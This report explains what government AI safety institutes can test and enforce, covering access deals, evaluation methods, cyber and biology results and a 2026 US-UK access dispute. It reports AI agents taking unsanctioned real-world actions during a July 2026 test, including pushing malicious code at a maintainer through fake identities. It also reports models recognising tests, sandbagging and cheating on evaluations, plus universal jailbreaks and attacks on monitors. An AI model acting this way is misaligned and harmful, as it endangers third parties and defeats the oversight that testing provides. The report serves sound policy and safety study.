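# What AI safety institutes can enforce: testing mandates, legal powers and control over deployed models

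## What are these bodies, and what does enforcement require?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities such as giving expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States and about ten other governments followed, including Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea. Most of these institutes have no legal authority over developers, the companies that train the models and usually run them for users. They test models before release with the developer's permission. If their staff find something alarming, they can tell the developer, tell ministers or publish the finding, but they cannot order the developer to act.

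### Why Britain built the first institute

The UK government made the original case for such a body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). At the time, the companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Private testers could not solve this problem alone, because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The government also wrote that states would need to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. It gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

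The institute was set up before the rules, which its findings were meant to inform. This order largely explains the limits ministers set at the start, under which a finding would not by itself have consequences for a developer. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily, and the technical means of reducing risks would be left to developers.

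The institute's early plans covered cybercrime, weapons, weak safeguards and loss of human control over AI systems, but also bias, manipulation and effects on democracy. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names), and it now describes its evaluations as covering risks to national security and public safety. It still does some work on social questions, running large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models".

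### Two new names in Washington

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It too started with agreements and no powers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda in August 2024 that set the terms for the institute to receive their major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

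On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government technology publication MeriTalk quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A week earlier he had described a place where companies could have a model checked, and added "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to uphold national security standards while innovators would no longer feel limited by them.

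CAISI kept its two 2024 testing agreements after its name changed, but MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The latest name stems from a dispute over the word "artificial". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies, according to the passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House added that the old name implied mere copying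 of human thought (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, saw an effort to improve the technology's public image.

By 30 September, one day after the order, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* used the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The dates make the order the likely cause. If so, the stated reason for the change concerns the word "artificial", not the centre's work. Stanciuc notes that the legal definition of the technology did not change. The centre's job also seems unchanged. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and cooperation with defence and intelligence agencies.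 It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty the centre already had in June 2025.

### Four kinds of body

Four kinds of organisation look for dangers in frontier models, and they differ mostly in what they can do after finding one.

AISI and CAISI are government institutes without legal powers. They have ties to the security services and no product to sell, but they need the developer's consent to see a model before its public release.

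Regulators do have legal powers. The main example for frontier models is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information and impose fines. A regulator may have far more authority over a model than an institute that knows more about it.

Private evaluators work when a developer hires or invites them. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who oversee it. These evaluators' independence is weakened because the developer sets the terms of access and need not ask them back.

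Developers' own safety teams see a model earliest and in most detail, and they work in the same company as the people who can change it. But they also answer to managers who want to sell it. In 2023, the UK government supported outside evaluation partly because outside evaluators would be free from commercial pressure, and partly because companies' reports about themselves were hard to verify.

A testing body is any organisation outside the developer that evaluates models, whether or not it has legal powers. Testing bodies include institutes, regulators and private evaluators.

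### Five steps from a danger to a limit

For a dangerous ability to end in a limit on the model, five things have to happen:

1. **Access.** A tester gets to use the model, with enough time and freedom to examine it properly.
2. **A finding.** The tester establishes what the model can do and how strong the evidence is.
3. **A decision.** Somebody judges that the danger is unacceptable.
4. **An order or an agreement.** An authority tells the developer to act, or the developer agrees to.
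5. **The act.** Somebody postpones the release, adds a safeguard, closes accounts or shuts the model down.

Of the steps in enforcement, testing covers access and the finding. A better test produces a better finding, which may make the later steps easier to argue for, but it does not carry them out. Someone must still use the finding to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for what benefit. Turning that decision into an order takes authority or persuasion, and carrying out the order takes control over the machines on which the model runs.

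Legal authority over an AI developer is different from technical control over its models. A legal power is authority in law to demand information or access, to order a change, or to punish refusal. A technical lever is a means built into a model, its hosting or its hardware by which an outside body could itself observe, limit or stop the system. If a developer refuses to comply, an official with a legal power can impose a fine or go to court, but the model may keep running in the meantime. A technical lever would let the official act without the developer's cooperation.

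Legal power over a model and technical control of it can exist separately. A regulator may have full authority to order a model off the market but no way to remove it except through the developer's engineers. A cloud company that rents servers to the developer can switch them off, but it has no public authority to judge whether the model is too dangerous to run. Legal power normally ends at the jurisdiction's borders. Technical control applies wherever the equipment is, but it doesn't affect copies running elsewhere.

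Voluntary agreements provide neither. They give an institute access for as long as both sides want them, and the renegotiation of the American agreements shows that the terms can change with a government's priorities.

### Ten days before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March, a tester at a government institute finds that the model gives serious help with a cyberattack. In the test, volunteers with little training use the model to break into a mock company network that normally only professionals can breach.

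The tester has access on 10 March because the developer granted it. Neither AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to demand a model. Only the developer can provide access, by opening an account on its own servers and perhaps switching off some safeguards so that the tester can see what the model does without them. If the developer had refused, the institute could have signed up as an ordinary customer on 20 March and made the same discovery, but everybody else would already have had the model by then.

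The tester is free to record what the test showed and equipped to do so, but the developer can still challenge the result. In 2023 the UK government conceded that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system or prove that its safeguards work. The developer can fairly ask whether the mock network was realistic, and whether the filters planned for the public version would have stopped the volunteers. That argument will take up some of the ten days.

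Someone then has to decide whether the help is serious enough to hold the model back. The test cannot settle this, because the same skill lets defenders find holes in their own networks and rival models may already offer nearly as much help. When the British institute was new, it disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. The developer can decide under its own safety policy. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified threshold of advanced cyber capability, and a model that meets it is a "covered frontier model". Someone still has to decide what happens to a model that meets the threshold.

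Suppose the institute's director and the responsible minister both think the release should wait. They can ask the developer to delay, and it may agree to spend two more weeks on the safeguards or to give early access only to vetted security firms. It may also refuse, and the institute cannot penalise it because their arrangement is voluntary. The EU AI Office does have legal powers over a developer that offers the model in Europe, though a formal procedure would have to move very fast to finish by 20 March. American policy relies on the companies to regulate themselves. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that, on the day of the renaming order, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as the bodies to deal with wrongdoing. Criminal investigators usually act after a crime has been committed, and none has been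 as of 10 March.

Even with an agreement or an order, the tester cannot carry it out itself. The developer's engineers would have to postpone the launch, retrain the model to refuse such requests, put a filter in front of it or restrict accounts, because the developer controls the systems involved. The cloud host could cut the power to the servers, but that is a crude remedy.

American guidance on accidents divides the work in the same way. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers AI agents that take significant actions without instruction and break through their operator's controls. Its ten practices include shutting down the unwanted activity and notifying the government. All ten are voluntary and meant mainly for the organisations that train or evaluate the agents.

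The obstacles to acting on a finding depend on who does the testing. The developer's own safety team would have had access for weeks and could take the finding directly to the engineers who can fix it, but executives with a launch date to meet would make the decision. A private evaluator might need the developer's permission even to publish, depending on its contract. A regulator could require a response but would then have to wait for the developer to carry it out.

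All of this assumes that the model stays on servers the developer controls. If the company planned an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, the ten days before 20 March would be the last chance to hold it back, because a later order to the developer would not reach the copies. Delaying a closed model also has limited value. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pace holds, keeping the invented model off the market would probably give defenders some months to prepare before an open model could match its abilities.

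## What does a government test of a model show?

A government test can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company network without human help, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one. A test can miss an ability because of how testers work, how long they have or what the developer lets them see.

### From access to the report

Access to models is voluntary, so the AI Security Institute has to negotiate it before testing. The institute also has to choose which models to test. It wrote in October 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models.

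The most basic kind of access lets testers send queries and read the answers, as a customer would. They can see how the public product behaves, but when the model refuses a request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusal. Testers therefore also ask for a version with some safeguards reduced or switched off. The deepest access lets them examine internal information, such as the model's activity while it works, or train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning). The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually works with the first two kinds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states in an appendix that AISI often cannot fine-tune the models and may therefore underestimate what they can do.

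Government testers often have little time with a model. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. On the hardest task, half of the successful runs took more than 15 hours. Four days is enough time for such runs if several happen in parallel, but a model that needed a week for the same task would have seemed unable to do it.

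Testing starts with automated tasks, the cheapest of which are sets of questions. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience score 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In cybersecurity, a "capture the flag" task requires the model to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. In longer tasks, the model writes a full laboratory protocol, which another model marks on a ten-point scale, and AISI has checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. The most realistic cyber test is a range, a simulated network that the model attacks alone over many steps. AISI normally runs each task ten times, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.

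Experts also attack the safeguards by hand. They pose as malicious users and look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

A third type of test measures uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with the model than without it. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. AISI reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks too, but it had yet to publish most of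 that work.

There is still no settled way to run such studies. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released the first public draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which offers guidance on them and is open for comment until 22 February.

After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards and decide about release, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Some detailed reports are also made public. The American and British institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1, published by NIST (2024), explains how the testers built an agent around the model, how many attempts they made at each task and how they handled uncertainty. But the Trends Report names no model or company, so a customer or regulator cannot tell from it which products had the weak safeguards.

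### What the tests have found

The Trends Report draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. Its main findings are that models have quickly become more capable and that there has been some progress in protecting them.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks for someone early in a security career | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
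| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified tasks related to a model copying itself to other computers | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours (another model, released six months later) |

The last row is the most encouraging, but it compares only two models in the area that developers defend best. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the one that took seven hours to break. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other recent systems. More capable models were barely better protected than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If that is right,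 a developer could strengthen its safeguards on request or under an order.

The cyber figures soon went out of date. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

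In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), earlier ranges had a deliberate weak point for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none.

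GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 they found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute. Such a ranking helps a government judge how far ahead its own companies are. It doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, because the leading models may be far more capable than a model needs to be to pose a danger.

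### Why a failed attempt proves little

When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't prove that the task is beyond it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a success a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and adds that it is unclear how far an ability seen in one setting will carry over to another.

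A test with few attempts can miss an attack that works only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who runs the task ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one.

A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests, it found that some failures were refusals or errors in using tools. Scores also depend on the software around the model. For the Trends Report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

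The computing budget can make an even larger difference. Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models could complete cyber tasks of roughly two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the run stops, the test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

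More computing power does not raise scores on every test. On a set of medical questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual computing budget. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it functions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and also warns that a low score may come from the set-up of the test. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a model's limit, but finding that point takes more time and money.

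The private evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten Zero Energy, which follows many of the standard recommendations for cyber defence. Both results could be right, because Irregular's targets may have been harder. But anyone who took the September finding as the limit of what the model could do to a well-protected company would have underestimated it.

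### Models that recognise the test or cheat

It is becoming harder for testers to assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sealed test environment and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

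A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence so far, from 2025, is fairly reassuring. For the Trends Report, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts and found no written intention to underperform. In a few cases, models detected the test and behaved differently. But the search could only catch what models wrote down, and AISI also found that models can underperform when instructed to. Its methods for detecting sandbagging became less accurate when it moved to a larger model and a more complex task.

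Cheating, by contrast, inflates test results. A model cheats when it reaches the goal without using the skill being tested, such as by finding an answer the testers failed to hide. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the transcript of a successful attempt to see how the model succeeded before treating the score as proof of ability.

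### The model on sale may differ from the model in the test

Developers keep changing their models before and after release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The first completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that gap, but the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. A finding about the first version would have been out of date, even though both versions had the same product name.

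Customers also change the product when they connect it to new tools, and the public version normally has safeguards that the tester's version lacked. AISI gives this warning about Zero Energy, where it switched the cyber safeguards off. Its results show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, but finding out how much of that an ordinary user could get from the public model requires a test with the safeguards on.

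### How AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026 an AISI test caused the kind of behaviour that the institute warns about. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

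The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

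If each run involved one model, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But that rate applies only to an unusual set-up. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and in a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the intended route would not work. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI also could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

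Private testers had similar trouble. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident in Irregular's cyber tests of OpenAI's models. Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new products' power. AISI's account makes that hard to believe in its own case, because the institute admits that its monitoring was poor and that it relied too long on an old judgement about the risk of internet access.

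AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring of runs and changing how it designs tests (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). It described this as a first phase, with more to do.

The pause lasted about two months, and developers could keep releasing models during it because the present system is voluntary. If the law had required AISI's agreement before each release, a fault in one institute's test environment might have delayed releases across the whole industry, or forced ministers to allow them without the most important tests.

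### Is the evidence firm enough to block a release?

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful example because its developer and the government tester agree about its abilities. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, a threshold the company sets itself, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards.

The case for blocking such a release starts with the strength of the result. If the model's true success rate on Zero Energy were as low as 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs. The attack was cheap and needed no human help. The remaining protection is the safeguards, and up to the Trends Report, AISI had been able to break those of every system it tested. Developers already rely on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists whether a model is ready to deploy among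 the decisions that its safety tests inform. It would be odd to accept test results as good enough for a company's decision but reject them as too weak for a government's. A mistaken delay can also end in a few weeks, whereas nobody can undo the harm from a mistaken release.

One argument against blocking the model is that the test was easier than a real attack might be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company might have caught it. The public version also has safeguards. Getting past those of one well-defended model took seven hours of expert work, which would deter many criminals. Blocking the model would also keep it from the people who defend networks. The science of testing is still young. The AI Security Institute's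 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the international network of institutes, which includes AISI and CAISI, completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret to prevent misuse, so independent experts cannot repeat them.

Making the decision at release is also open to objection, because a block on release would not address risks that arise earlier. In the July incident, the danger came from models inside a test environment, in a configuration that no customer could buy. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

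The strength of evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The Zero Energy result seems strong enough to justify a short delay while testers attack the public version with its safeguards on. That second test would address the main weakness in the evidence and could take days rather than months. A long ban would require more evidence, including some evidence that the model gives attackers substantial help that they cannot get from products already on the market.

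The burden of proof may matter more than any single test result. A government that has to prove a model is dangerous can sometimes do so with today's tests, but a developer can't use them to prove that its model is safe, because no number of failed attempts rules out an ability that a larger budget or better tools would reveal. Strictly requiring proof of safety would therefore keep every frontier model off the market. A workable rule would have to specify which tests a model must pass, on what budget and with which safeguards in place, and regulators would have to accept that some dangerous models will pass.

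## What can Britain's institute obtain without legal powers?

Britain has no rule about which tests a model must pass before release. AISI needs developers' agreement both to get access to a model and to get a developer to act on a finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute depends on the goodwill of the leading developers and that changing this would take legislation. Developers have voluntarily given AISI early access to leading models and versions with some safeguards switched off, and have fixed weaknesses that its staff found. In September 2026, however, a request from the US government interrupted that access.

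### What the agreements leave to the developer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate arrangement with each company. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In December 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and normally neither can sue the other for failing to do it. In May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and helping society withstand AI risks.

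In practice, the developer decides most of what matters to a tester. It chooses which models to share. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview but held back a later model, Mythos 5.1. The developer also decides how long testing can last (AISI had four days for GPT-6.2 Astra) and whether testers may work without the filters or train the model further.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) names no companies in its Trends Report, but it has also published results about named models, some of them unflattering. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Six weeks later, OpenAI gave the institute early access to the next Astra model, so in that case at least, AISI did not lose access after publishing an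 unflattering result.

### What AISI offers in return

When a developer announces that its own model has a dangerous new ability, people may suspect it of advertising. AISI can check the claim against its own records. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment* that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. A company can make such comparisons among its own models, but it seldom has early access to a rival's.

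AISI can also draw on government knowledge. For example, the cyber defence agency reviewed AISI's hardest range. A private tester would struggle to get that kind of help.

Developers also get free expert labour from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In February 2026 it published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally to watch what their models do. A developer would otherwise have to hire people for this work, and its own staff may overlook flaws in a system they built. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use, including the American one.

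The government has money to continue this work. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget put £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer that can get a credible outside test in its own country has less reason to submit its model to AISI.

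### What its findings have changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote in the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Both accounts are fairly specific, though they come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking responsive.

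A developer can easily agree to repairs of this kind, because it wants its filters to work and fixing one need not delay the launch. Postponing a release would hurt the developer much more, since rivals may launch first and take its customers.

No title or summary on AISI's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions a developer postponing or cancelling a release on the institute's advice. This may still have happened, since AISI could give such advice in private and a company could move a date it had never announced. But the public record does show that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though AISI's results supported its "Critical" rating.

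AISI has had a more visible effect on its own government. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter in which it had briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". One of its four proposed principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.

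Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier to ask what they were seeing in their own research. The institute had persuaded the Prime Minister, but he too made only a modest request of the developers. His office says he asked them to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### Seventeen days without early access

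Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. AISI was not among those partners, and the White House's request had not yet become public. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

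OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI tested it that same week. The institute therefore had access to the newest top model from one American company but not the other. When the Mythos story came out, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham and President Trump met at the United Nations in New York that day.

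On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cyber policy office. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them.

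On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the news the second blow to AISI that month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* and reported that British ministers were preparing to call for international regulation.

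Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have lasted longer. The official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", and 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

The practical loss was limited in some ways. AISI could still test models that were already on sale, and it published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra during the 17 days. For the first week, its own pause in high-risk cyber tests after the July incident was still in force. The White House had also asked to go first, not to exclude Britain permanently. But early access may begin less than two weeks before a launch, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 17-day gap can cover the whole period in which a finding could still affect a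 release.

The White House applied little pressure in public. It made a request, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with it, according to Politico. The companies had good reason to take such a request seriously. In June the United States had temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models. By August, according to a CNBC story summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, officials were also approving which organisations got early access to frontier models. The White House called that scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

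AISI could not threaten anything comparable. A developer that withheld a model from AISI broke no British law and paid no fine, so if Washington and London wanted different things, it was safer to do what Washington wanted. A British legal duty to share models would have given the companies a reason to resist Washington, though it might also have left them facing incompatible demands from two governments.

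A more hopeful reading is that the arrangement proved resilient. AISI regained access in under three weeks without any new law, and OpenAI gave it a pre-release model in November. British diplomacy may have helped, or American officials may have decided that they valued a second set of tests. But if the White House changed its mind for its own reasons, it could do so again, and AISI would have no better way to object.

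### Why a finding binds only a developer that has promised to act

Even when AISI gets full access in good time, its work ends with a report. What happens next depends largely on the developer's safety framework, a document in which the company says which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

A typical framework sets thresholds, which might include the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. If a model crosses a threshold, the company promises to take steps such as adding stronger safeguards before release. An AISI finding can be the evidence that the model has crossed it. The company's staff then decide whether to accept that evidence, and its executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

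At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks like this. They also promised, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is about the closest the voluntary system has come to a rule that a bad result stops a release. But the companies set the thresholds themselves and judge whether the risks stay below them. If a company has made no promise about a particular danger, AISI has no commitment to hold it to, even if AISI can prove the danger exists.

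Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety framework. These were promises to stop when safeguards were not ready, whatever rivals did, and Anthropic did not need AISI's consent to remove them. A serious argument against such commitments is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones carry on and may soon offer the same abilities with weaker protection. The pause then does the company great harm and may not make anyone safer. But under the old commitments, an outside tester with an alarming finding could point to Anthropic's own published words and ask it to stop. Now the tester has to persuade the company that stopping is wise, and Anthropic can fairly answer that this depends on what its competitors are doing.

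AISI has tried to influence these promises before any test takes place. In September 2024 it invited companies and researchers to a conference on designing safety frameworks. It has also worked on safety cases, which it defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a safety case template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities.

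A safety case contains specific claims that a tester can try to disprove. If a developer argues that its model cannot break into a certain kind of network, a single test in which the model does so refutes the argument. But this delays the release only if the developer has promised to wait until it has a sound argument.

### The case for keeping access voluntary

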